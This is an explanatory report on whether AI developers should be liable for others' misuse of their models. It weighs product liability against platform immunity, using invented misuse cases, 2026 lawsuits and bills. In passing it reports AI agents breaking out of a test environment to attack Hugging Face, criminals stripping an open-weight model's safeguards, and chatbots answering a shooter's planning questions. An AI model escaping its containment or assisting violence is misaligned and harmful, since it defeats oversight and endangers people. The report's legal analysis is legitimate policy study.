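# Should AI developers answer for misuse of their models as manufacturers, or be protected as platforms?

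## What the choice is about: makers, hosts and misuse by others

Developer liability for AI misuse is the legal responsibility a company may bear for training and releasing a general-purpose AI model that someone else uses to do harm. The wrongdoer is liable in any case, but wrongdoers are often abroad, in prison or without money. Victims therefore look for someone else to sue, and the developer is an obvious candidate.

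Lawmakers deciding who is liable for misuse of AI models are choosing between two older bodies of law, or looking for something in between. Manufacturers of cars or power tools pay for injuries caused by defects in their products, while online platforms, at least in the United States, mostly do not pay for what their users post. In March 2026 the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", as Tran explained in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026). The European Union has moved towards treating developers as manufacturers, at least formally. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

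### The chain of people, and three cases

Several other parties may stand between the developer and the victim. A deployer, such as a firm selling a tool for writing advertisements, builds a service on someone else's model and offers it to users. Some companies play both roles, as OpenAI does by training its models and running ChatGPT. A modifier changes the model after release. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The user types the requests. The victim may never have used the model, and so may never have accepted the terms of use in which developers forbid misuse and limit their own liability.

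They differ a good deal in what they could do to prevent harm. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can use safeguards such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring and closing accounts. A deployer usually knows its customers better than the developer does. Once the parameters of an open-weight model are public, the developer can no longer monitor users or cut off access, and a modifier can remove any refusals added in training.

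Three invented cases will serve as tests throughout.

In Case A, a man with an ordinary chatbot account spends some weeks planning a shooting. He asks the chatbot about weapons, when a shopping centre is most crowded and how fast the police usually arrive. The chatbot answers most of his questions. He then kills several strangers. The developer has the whole conversation on its servers.

In Case B, swindlers subscribe to an advertisement-writing service that a deployer has built on another company's model. They use it to write polished advertisements for a nonexistent investment fund and post them on a social network, and hundreds of people lose their savings. Each request to the service looks like one an honest fund manager might make.

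In Case C, criminals download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards with some further training, and use it to break into a hospital's computers and lock the patient records. Operations stop and a patient dies. The developer has no log of any of this.

### Misuse, malfunction and harm to the user

In this report, misuse means harmful use of a model, by someone other than its developer, that breaks the developer's rules or the law. It differs from malfunction, where the model does something nobody wanted, as when an AI medical assistant tells a nurse the wrong dose. In Cases A, B and C, the problem is that the model does roughly what the user asked. Misuse also differs from harm to the user, where the conversation itself injures the person having it.

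The distinction matters because many of the best-known lawsuits concern harm to users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the plaintiffs represent a teenager who took his own life after months of what Tran describes as emotionally manipulative conversations with a chatbot. They argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. Such a case can show whether a court will treat a chatbot as a product and whether it will examine design choices. It can show much less about misuse, because no criminal used the chatbot to harm the boy, and he was himself the customer. A developer could lose every such suit and still have a respectable defence in Case A.

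Many suits closer to Case A were filed in 2026. By early September, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over consumer harm and wrongful death (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Thirty of these were new and concerned the February 2026 massacre at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The plaintiffs include teachers, students and a principal who were there (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). They were bystanders to the suspect's use of ChatGPT, and they allege that OpenAI knew of the plan and made a "conscious decision" not to alert the authorities. They also allege that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to call the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

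OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a separate suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it had no way of knowing about the plan and did not owe anyone a warning that might have stopped the shooting. None of the claims on either side has been established yet. The allegation quoted from Tumbler Ridge is about what a company did with something it had learned, which is narrower than a complaint that the model was badly made. Even if those plaintiffs won completely, Case C, where the developer could learn nothing, might remain unresolved.

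In some suits, the user may be both an injured party and a would-be criminal. One that Law360 covered in *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him.

### What a manufacturer answers for

Both templates belong to tort law, the part of civil law under which an injured person sues for money. The most common tort is negligence. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in its position, and thereby caused real harm. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to show a lack of care, so the defendant pays even if it was as careful as anyone could be.

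Product liability law makes manufacturers answer for harm caused by defective products. American lawyers sort defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design in a single item, such as a hairline crack in one bottle. A design defect affects the whole product line, as when the design specifies glass that is too thin for every bottle. A warning defect is a failure to tell buyers about a danger they could have avoided had they known, such as selling drain cleaner with no warning about fumes on the label.

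Of these, only a design defect fits misuse comfortably. The complaint would be that the developer shipped a model whose safeguards were too weak. Copies of a model are normally identical, so a manufacturing defect would have to be something like a corrupted file. Warnings help people who want to avoid the harm, but the users in all three cases want to cause it. The label "strict" can mislead here, because many American courts will find a design defective only if the plaintiff can point to a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer one that the maker could have used at acceptable cost. That is close to asking whether the maker was careful. The tests, and whether a model is a product at all, need a separate section.

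Under either theory, plaintiffs must prove both factual and proximate cause. Factual cause means that the harm would not have happened anyway. In Case B, the swindlers could probably have written the advertisements themselves, though more slowly and with more spelling mistakes. Proximate cause means that the harm is closely enough connected to an act for the actor to be legally responsible. A deliberate crime by someone else is the classic reason for finding no proximate cause, though courts make exceptions, mainly where the crime was foreseeable.

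### Publishers, newsstands and the Prodigy ruling

The protection of platforms has its origin in the law of defamation, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. Under the old English and American rule, anyone who repeated a defamatory statement was as liable as the person who first made it, even with no reason to suspect that it was false. *Section 230* (Dickinson, 2025) describes how the rise of mass media weakened this rule. Newspapers reprinted telegraphed stories from agencies such as the Associated Press and could not check each one. Courts came to hold that a paper reprinting an agency story was liable only if it had been careless. They later extended the idea to radio and television as conduit liability, under which a company that merely carries another's words is liable only if it is at fault, for instance because it knew that the words were defamatory.

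Libraries and newsstands were in a similar position. Lawyers call them distributors, and they were liable for a defamatory statement in what they circulated only if they knew, or had reason to know, of it. A newspaper that chose and edited its contents was a publisher and bore the full risk of liability.

Courts then had to decide how to classify online services. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated CompuServe, which carried an outside firm's newsletter without reviewing it, as a kind of newsstand. Prodigy, a rival with at least two million subscribers, had marketed itself as family-friendly. It used software to screen postings for offensive language and appointed "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. When an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, the firm sued Prodigy for libel. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York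 trial court agreed that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores and libraries. But it ruled that Prodigy's "conscious choice" to exercise editorial control made it a publisher, despite Prodigy's argument that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, far too many to read.

Stratton Oakmont agreed to drop its $200 million suit against Prodigy that October, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press in *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). By then the ruling had alarmed Congress, because a service that removed some bad material became liable for all the rest, while a service that removed nothing avoided liability. The equivalent for AI would be holding a developer responsible for every answer its model gave because it had trained the model to refuse some requests.

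### Section 230 and its broad reading

Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote the response, which became law in 1996 as Section 230 of the Communications Act. Under its main provision, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

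Ordinary publishers are liable for what they print, and Section 230 exists to stop courts from treating platforms like them. The advocacy group Public Knowledge explains in *Sorry Sydney* that the statute protects the activity of publishing other people's material, not publishers as a class. People often miss this distinction when they say that a platform must decide whether it is a publisher or a neutral host, as if the law protected publishers.

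Courts apply the key sentence by asking three questions, listed in Brannon and Holmes's report for Congress, *Section 230* (2024). Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service? Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker? Does the claim arise from information that somebody else provided? If any answer is no, the protection does not apply. The third question is the hard one for AI developers, and a later section discusses it.

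Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal prosecutions, intellectual property claims and, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims. Congress added the sex-trafficking exception after a federal appeals court rejected a suit by three girls whose traffickers had advertised them on the website Backpage.com. The girls alleged that the site had designed its rules to help the traffickers. None of these exceptions would obviously help the victims in Cases A, B and C, who would bring civil claims for negligence or defective design.

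The Fourth Circuit's decision in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) gave Section 230 much of its reach. Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, an anonymous America Online (AOL) user advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at the number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly, but more postings appeared, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for negligence, arguing that Section 230 protected it only from liability as a publisher and that, like a newsstand, it was liable once he had told it about the hoax.

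The court disagreed. It classed distributors as a type of publisher, so the statute protected them too, and it barred suits over a service's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish or withdraw a message. Its practical reasons have held up better than its reading of "publisher". If a complaint were enough to create liability, a service with millions of postings would delete whatever anyone complained about, true or false. A service that looked for bad material would also gain the knowledge that made it liable, which would discourage it from looking. This second concern applies with some force to AI developers, since monitoring accounts is one of their main safeguards.

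The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 1998, and many other federal courts followed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc. (4th Cir.)*. Dickinson considers the broad reading defensible on the text but far from inevitable. Courts could have limited the protection to services that moderate, or kept the newsstand rule for services that knew about the unlawful content. They sometimes even applied the statute to claims that an app's design was unsafe, which have little to do with publishing.

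Section 230 protection has recently become less valuable in one respect. Its great practical benefit was that it ended suits early and cheaply. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge refuses it this protection. Mike Masnick, a critic of the ruling, explains on Techdirt's *Section 230* page that the court now treats the statute as a defence to liability, no longer as immunity from being sued. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that smaller services, unlike Meta, cannot afford years of litigation.

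### The European exemption for hosts

European law applies roughly the rule that Zeran argued for. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a company that stores information for a user is not liable for it as long as the company does not know that the content is illegal. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it, or it loses the exemption. If a victim claims damages, the company counts as knowing if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

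The recitals address some of the *Zeran* court's concerns. A vague sense that people use the service for illegal purposes does not count as knowledge, and a notice counts only if it is precise and well supported enough for a diligent company to assess. A host that loses the exemption is liable only if a court finds a ground for liability elsewhere in EU or national law.

In Case B, a European social network could carry the fraudulent advertisements without liability until a cheated saver sent it a proper notice, and would then have to remove them promptly. The company whose model wrote them has a weaker claim to this exemption, which covers only information supplied by users, not by the provider itself.

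## The case for treating developers as manufacturers

Many American legislators view a company as a manufacturer if it cannot claim to be a mere host. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican behind most of the bills described below, compared AI with a toy car in a September 2025 statement, reprinted in Sheridan Express' *Hawley Bill Would Allow Americans to Sue AI Companies for Liability* (2025). Parents can sue the maker when a defective toy car breaks and injures their child, and Hawley asked why AI should be different.

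The comparison does not quite reach misuse. A toy car that breaks has failed at what its owner wanted from it, while a chatbot that helps to plan a shooting has done what its user asked. Supporters of manufacturer liability therefore need a longer argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer designs the model, decides when to release it and profits from its use.
2. The developer can foresee the common kinds of misuse.
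3. It can prevent many of them more cheaply than the victims or the police can.
4. Whoever can prevent a foreseeable harm most cheaply should bear its cost.
5. Liability also spreads losses that would ruin a single victim, and it forces facts into the open.

On this view, a developer should pay when weak safeguards allow foreseeable misuse. Some supporters would make it pay no matter how good its safeguards were.

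### Design, profit and foresight

Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, accuse AI companies of often neglecting safety in designing their products because they would rather get them to market quickly. They make this accusation in their one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

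The argument that developers should pay because they profit is weaker. A developer collects only part of the value its model creates, because much of it goes to users who finish their work sooner. If the developer must pay for all the harm but keeps only some of the benefit, it may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Supporters of liability usually reply that carmakers and drug companies are in the same position, and that a government can subsidise products it wants more of without leaving injured third parties uncompensated. This reply is stronger for a profitable chatbot than for a free open-weight model, whose publisher may have no sales revenue to pay from.

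Developers' terms of use forbid fraud, hacking and weapons work, so they can hardly claim that they didn't foresee such uses. But kitchen knife makers also foresee that some people will use knives to stab others. Foreseeability in that loose sense would cover nearly every crime, and courts have not held knife makers liable for murders committed with their products.

Supporters can reasonably answer that developers learn far more about misuse than knife makers do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Other such incidents followed. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that only the company in the first incident could plead ignorance, because after the second or third everyone knew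 what the models could do. Nobody had asked for those hacks, so they were malfunctions rather than misuse, but the same reasoning applies to misuse. A developer that has already closed many accounts for one kind of fraud is familiar with that kind of fraud.

### The cheapest preventer

The central step comes from the economics of accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. Suppose a $5 guard on a machine would prevent injuries costing $500, and workers could avoid the same injuries only by working at half speed. If the manufacturer pays for injuries, it will fit the guard. If the workers pay, it may not, because many buyers will never notice that the guard is missing. The court only has to pick the party best placed to compare the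 cost of a precaution with the cost of the harm, and does not have to design the guard itself.

A developer often looks like that party, because one improvement to a filter applies to every user at once. The people in the shopping centre in Case A could have done nothing to protect themselves, and the police had no reason to look at a man who had so far only typed. Durbin says that letting victims sue "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

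The developer is not always the party best placed to prevent the harm. In Case B, each request for an advertisement looked legitimate. The deployer was better placed because it could have checked whether the investment fund existed, and perhaps the bank that moved the savings was too. In Case C, the hospital could have kept backup copies of its records, while the developer could have acted only before release. Supporters can accept all this, because under Calabresi's principle courts look for the best-placed party each time. But the principle then supports liability in only some misuse cases, so some of the supporters' slogans are too broad.

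Safeguards also burden honest users. A filter strict enough to stop every poisoner will refuse some nurses and crime novelists. A developer that pays for each misuse but loses little when it turns away an honest user will predictably refuse too often. A court that asks whether a reasonable alternative design existed can weigh these refusals against the alternative. Under a rule that makes the developer pay whether or not a better design existed, wrongful refusals affect its decisions only if they drive customers away.

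### Spreading losses and exposing facts

American product liability had a second justification from early on. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued in a separate opinion that the manufacturer should pay even without proof of carelessness. He reasoned that an injury can overwhelm the person who suffers it, while the manufacturer can insure against it and add a little to the price of every bottle. A developer with millions of subscribers could compensate the families in Case A the same way, for a few cents per subscriber.

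Loss-spreading is an argument for insurance, though, and lawsuits are an expensive form of insurance. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell put legal and administrative costs at about a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. A public compensation fund would probably be cheaper, but it would encourage better safeguards only if developers paid into it according to how much misuse their models enabled. The loss-spreading argument therefore depends on the argument about prevention and adds only modestly to it.

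The argument that lawsuits uncover facts holds up better on its own. Once a suit survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge case allege that OpenAI staff recommended calling the police before the shooting, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways for outsiders to find out whether they did. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that current law does not require AI companies to report it when hostile groups exploit their most advanced models. Critics can fairly reply that most suits settle, often in secret, and that a reporting law would produce the facts sooner, though it would produce only the facts its drafters thought to ask for.

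### Harms larger than the company

All of this assumes that the developer can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone start an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But a court can take no more than the company has, so the company's expected loss from lawsuits is a thousandth of $50 billion, or $50 million. If it cared only about money, it would spend no more than that on removing the risk, and larger damages wouldn't change this. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Insurance would make somewhat more money available, but no insurer will cover $1 trillion, and a bad enough catastrophe might leave no working court to sue in.

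In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers strictly liable by classing the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, the category in which American courts put blasting with explosives. He would also have courts award punitive damages for near misses without requiring malice or recklessness. Punitive damages are sums on top of compensation, and courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. By a near miss, Weil means a harm small enough for the developer to pay for, but of a kind that shows the developer risked causing a far larger one.

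The idea is to collect the unpayable part of the bill in advance. In simplified form, let *q* be the probability of the catastrophe, *L* the part of the loss that nobody could ever collect, and *n* the number of near misses that one would expect from the same model. The punitive award for each near miss is then

*D* = *qL* / *n*

In the example, *L* is $950 billion, the trillion minus the company's $50 billion. If we expect ten near misses, such as attempted poisonings that sicken a few dozen people, each carries a punitive award of $95 million. The ten awards total $950 million, which with the original $50 million equals the expected harm of $1 billion. This gives the developer a financial reason to take the whole risk seriously before a catastrophe happens. Weil would set the award higher where the precaution that could have prevented the small harm would also have made the catastrophe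 less likely. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

The weak point is *q*, the chance that a model will help to start an epidemic. No jury knows it, and experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Weil's side can answer that ordinary damages in effect set the unpayable part of the risk at zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. A harder problem arises when a catastrophe is likely to come without warnings. If *n* is 0.01 instead of 10, the formula gives an award of $95 billion, and the company is judgment-proof again. The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. A $95 million punitive award would be more than 47 times the $2 million in compensation for the sick. Courts would have to make an exception,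 or Congress would have to set the charge in some other form.

The proposal matters most for misuse whose harm could spread out of control, such as work on pathogens. It adds little in Case B, where the losses are serious but a large developer could cover them.

### Strict liability or negligence

Supporters of treating developers as manufacturers disagree about how much fault a victim must prove. Weil objects to negligence mainly because courts apply it narrowly. They ask whether the defendant left out a particular precaution, such as a better filter, and seldom whether it should have released the product at all. If no known precaution would have worked, the developer wins and the victims bear the loss. Strict liability makes the developer weigh the risk that remains after precautions when it decides what to release.

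This is a stricter rule than manufacturers face. A carmaker is liable only for harm caused by a defect, not for every death on the road or every bank robbery with a getaway car. Weil draws his rule from the law on blasting. The comparison is debatable, because courts hesitate to call an activity abnormally dangerous when it is in common use, and more than a billion people use AI. His supporters can point out that only a handful of companies train the most advanced models.

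Ohm takes a middle position, that Congress should impose strict liability on developers and deployers for serious physical injury or death connected with an AI cyberattack, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. That would cover the dead patient in Case C but not the hospital's cancelled operations. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a milder "duty of care" that would require companies to design products to prevent catastrophic risks (Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Hawley has spoken of recklessness, which is harder for a victim to prove than negligence.

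### The bills in Congress

Hawley's first attempt was the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S.1993), which he introduced in June 2023 with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would have removed the Section 230 defence from civil claims and state criminal charges based on an online service's use or provision of generative AI. It would have created no new liability, so plaintiffs would still have had to prove a claim under existing federal or state law. Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

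The *AI LEAD Act*, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, goes much further. It would class AI systems as products, a question that courts are still working out for chatbots, and give victims four grounds for suing a developer. They could prove careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also show that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Liability on this last ground is strict, so the developer would be liable even if it "exercised all possible care". A victim claiming careless design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not make clear whether this requirement also applies to strict liability claims.

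Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the United States Attorney General could sue. Because harm includes financial loss, the Act would help the cheated savers in Case B. Developers could not use their terms and conditions to waive these rights or unreasonably limit liability. The Act would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, warns that this raises due process questions.

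Two provisions fit poorly with the argument that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The first would require a court to dismiss a deployer from the case on request, provided that the developer was a party and able to pay, and that the deployer had neither substantially modified the system nor deliberately misused it. In Case B, that would probably release the advertising service, although it was better placed than the developer to catch the swindlers. Under the second, which matters in Case C, the developer escapes strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by a modification that it had not authorised or "reasonably anticipated". Publishers of open-weight models know that people modify them to remove refusals, so the exception might not protect these publishers at all.

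The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, endorsed the AI LEAD Act, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The Senate referred the bill to that committee, and the tracker PolicySoup lists no later step in its *AI LEAD Act* entry.

The hacking incidents of 2026 revived the subject. At the 30 September hearing where Ohm testified, Hawley said of AI agents that "at the end of the day, they're a product", and that the people who made one recklessly should be responsible if it crashed a hospital emergency room. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that his position put him at odds with much of his party, and that most other Republicans on the panel stressed competition with China. Senators of both parties nonetheless argued for civil and criminal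 liability for both makers and users, saying it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, followed with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal hacking statute. That statute requires proof that the defendant knew the facts that made its access unauthorised, which is hard to show when a program acted unprompted. According to a Chinese-language report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability under the bill if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. This is essentially a negligence standard, with prison as a possible penalty. The Attorney General and state attorneys general could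 bring cases, and Ohm wanted Congress to let consumers sue too. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced the bill, while LaCasse described only plans to do so.

A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In March the White House had asked Congress to bar states from penalising developers for misuse by others. By mid-October Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, was writing of the administration's "embrace of legal liability" to enforce AI safety.

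### Case A under the manufacturer's rule

The argument is strongest in Case A. The developer had weeks of conversation on its servers, the danger was a familiar kind, and nobody else could have spotted it as easily. In a negligence claim, the families would ask whether a reasonable company would have noticed a man asking about weapons, crowds and police response times. If the judge let the claim reach a jury, they would have a good chance of persuading it that a reasonable company would have noticed.

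If the developer's monitoring had been excellent, and the man had spread his questions over several accounts and posed as a novelist, the developer should win under negligence. Under Weil's rule it would still pay, unless the court treated the shooter's crime as relieving the developer of responsibility. The AI LEAD Act falls between the two, because the families would still need to show a defect.

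They would also have a timing problem, because under the Act a product must be defective at "the time of sale or distribution". That works for a toy car, but the best complaint in Case A may be about what the company failed to do weeks later, when the conversation was already on its servers. A plaintiff could argue that a developer distributes a hosted chatbot afresh each time someone opens it, but ordinary negligence law fits the complaint better. Florida's attorney general would avoid this problem by targeting the crime itself. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes a proposal for heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes.

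## The case for shielding developers from misuse claims

Florida's proposal would punish a company for a crime that its customer committed. Defenders of a liability shield think this is unfair because the person who commits a crime should answer for it, and harmful because suing the toolmaker mostly makes the tool worse for honest users.

Supporters of shielding developers disagree about how much new law it requires. Some argue that Section 230 already protects AI developers, while others want Congress to write a new immunity for AI. The White House wants federal law to stop states from penalising developers for other people's crimes. The reasons for these positions largely overlap.

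### The wrongdoer and the general-purpose tool

The man in Case A decided to kill strangers. The developer had forbidden this use of its model and earned only his subscription fee. People don't sue the maker of a word processor when someone uses it to write a ransom note. Even Tran, who has doubts about the White House's plan, says it is well established that companies are not liable for what third parties do with legally marketed products.

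More than one person can be responsible for the same harm. If a landlord ignores a broken lock for months and a burglar then attacks a tenant, the burglar can go to prison and the landlord can still have to compensate the tenant. Defenders of a shield would say that the landlord had only one lock to fix, while a general-purpose model has no single weak point. Many dangerous requests look exactly like innocent ones. A woman who asks how someone might hide a tracking device in a car may be a stalker, or she may suspect that her former husband is tracking her.

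Monitoring accounts runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and ten of them are planning a shooting. A very good monitoring system that flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other users, will still flag about 10,000 innocent people, more than a thousand for each planner it caught. A developer that reported them all to the police would do a good deal of harm.

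But the developer could read the conversations first. At ten minutes each, that would take one employee about a year, which a large developer can easily afford. Checking those conversations may well count as reasonable care. The difficulty of making a general-purpose tool safe is therefore a good argument against making developers pay regardless of how careful they were, but a much weaker argument against making careless developers pay.

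### Hindsight and the cost of weak suits

Defenders of a shield distrust how courts decide what was reasonable. A jury in Case A would read the man's questions already knowing that he killed people, so every question about crowds would look sinister. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and told others that the city had declined to pay and a flood had followed. About three quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense, but most of the second group found the city negligent for declining.

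Surgeons and drivers are also judged in hindsight, and nobody proposes immunity for them. But developers may have far more chances to go wrong. A surgeon performs perhaps a few hundred operations a year, whereas a popular chatbot has millions of conversations a day. After a crime, the plaintiffs' lawyers can search the criminal's whole chat history for a single sentence that should have alarmed someone. Lawmakers could reduce this problem without abolishing liability by setting clear standards in advance.

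A developer that is sued has to pay lawyers even if it wins. If getting a suit dismissed costs $400,000, OpenAI can easily afford it, but a company with five employees may have to settle or close. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, warns that small companies in particular may judge the legal risk too great and keep useful tools off the market.

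Congress could exempt small companies from misuse suits. A House draft bill from June 2026 placed its main safety duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small company can publish a dangerous model, and under an exemption the victims could sue only the criminal who misused it. Dismissing weak suits early would address the complaint about costs more directly while letting strong suits proceed.

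### Collateral censorship

The most distinctive argument for a shield is that liability can deprive people outside the lawsuit of lawful speech. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, used the term *collateral censorship* in *Free Speech and Hostile Environments* (1999) for what happens when the state threatens to hold one person liable for another's speech, and the first silences the second to stay safe. The Supreme Court had raised a similar worry in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the city had not needed to prove that he knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that under such a rule booksellers would stock only what they had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books as well.

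For AI, the argument comes down to a gap between two sums. Take one type of request, and let *v* be the average value of an answer to everyone who benefits from it, *m* the developer's profit on it, *p* the probability that it leads to harm and *H* the size of that harm. Answering does more good than harm when

*v* > *pH*

but a developer that pays for all the harm will answer only when

*m* > *pH*

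Suppose an answer about tracking devices is worth $2 on average, and the developer earns two cents from it. If one answer in a million leads to $100,000 of harm, the expected harm is ten cents per answer. Society gains $1.90 from each answer, but a developer who is liable for the harm loses eight cents and will refuse to answer.

Carmakers face the same gap, but a carmaker that fears lawsuits has to spend money on better brakes, while a developer can refuse more requests at almost no cost. Customers may leave if it refuses too often, but many of them pay nothing, and competitors under the same threat of liability would refuse the same things.

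A court can weigh wrongful refusals in a negligence case, but defenders of a shield doubt that this works in practice, because the jury sees the grieving family and not the thousands of people whose questions went unanswered. They have a point, although a developer can call witnesses to describe those people. Collateral censorship is a serious objection to strict liability, but it is not enough to justify immunity.

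Critics can also question whether the censorship is "collateral." Prodigy's users wrote their own messages and cared about them, while a chatbot's answers are written by the developer's own model. Newspapers have to worry about libel in their own articles, and few people call this censorship by proxy. The best reply is that the user still has more at stake in an answer than the developer, which has no particular reason to care about any one of the millions its model gives each day.

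### The right to receive information

American constitutional law protects readers as well as speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Americans who wanted to read the material had First Amendment rights, even though the foreign publishers may have had none. Chatbot users could likewise object to a liability rule that cuts them off from lawful information.

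The right to receive speech has limits. Tran reports that the judge in *Garcia* found Character Technologies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". If they are not speech, it is harder to claim a right to receive them. Courts have also allowed suits over published instructions for crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that the killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book.

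Developers would dispute that. In Case B, where the requests looked honest, the developer has the stronger argument. In Case A, the chatbot answered one man's questions for weeks as his plan developed, which is closer to advising him than to selling a book to the public.

### Whether Section 230 already covers AI

The simplest way for developers to get a shield would be to persuade courts that Section 230, which Congress enacted in 1996, already protects them. *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, sets out the argument. On this view, a model's output derives from training data supplied by other people and a prompt supplied by the user, while the developer provides only the tool. Courts have traditionally treated tools that rely on objective factors as neutral, and a model would be another such tool.

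But a chatbot composes new text and seldom just quotes what it has read. Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal. *Reason*, which quotes him, also discusses whether the chatbot itself might count as the separate content provider. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, objects that someone defamed by a chatbot would then have nobody to sue. Victims of misuse, however, could at least sue the criminal.

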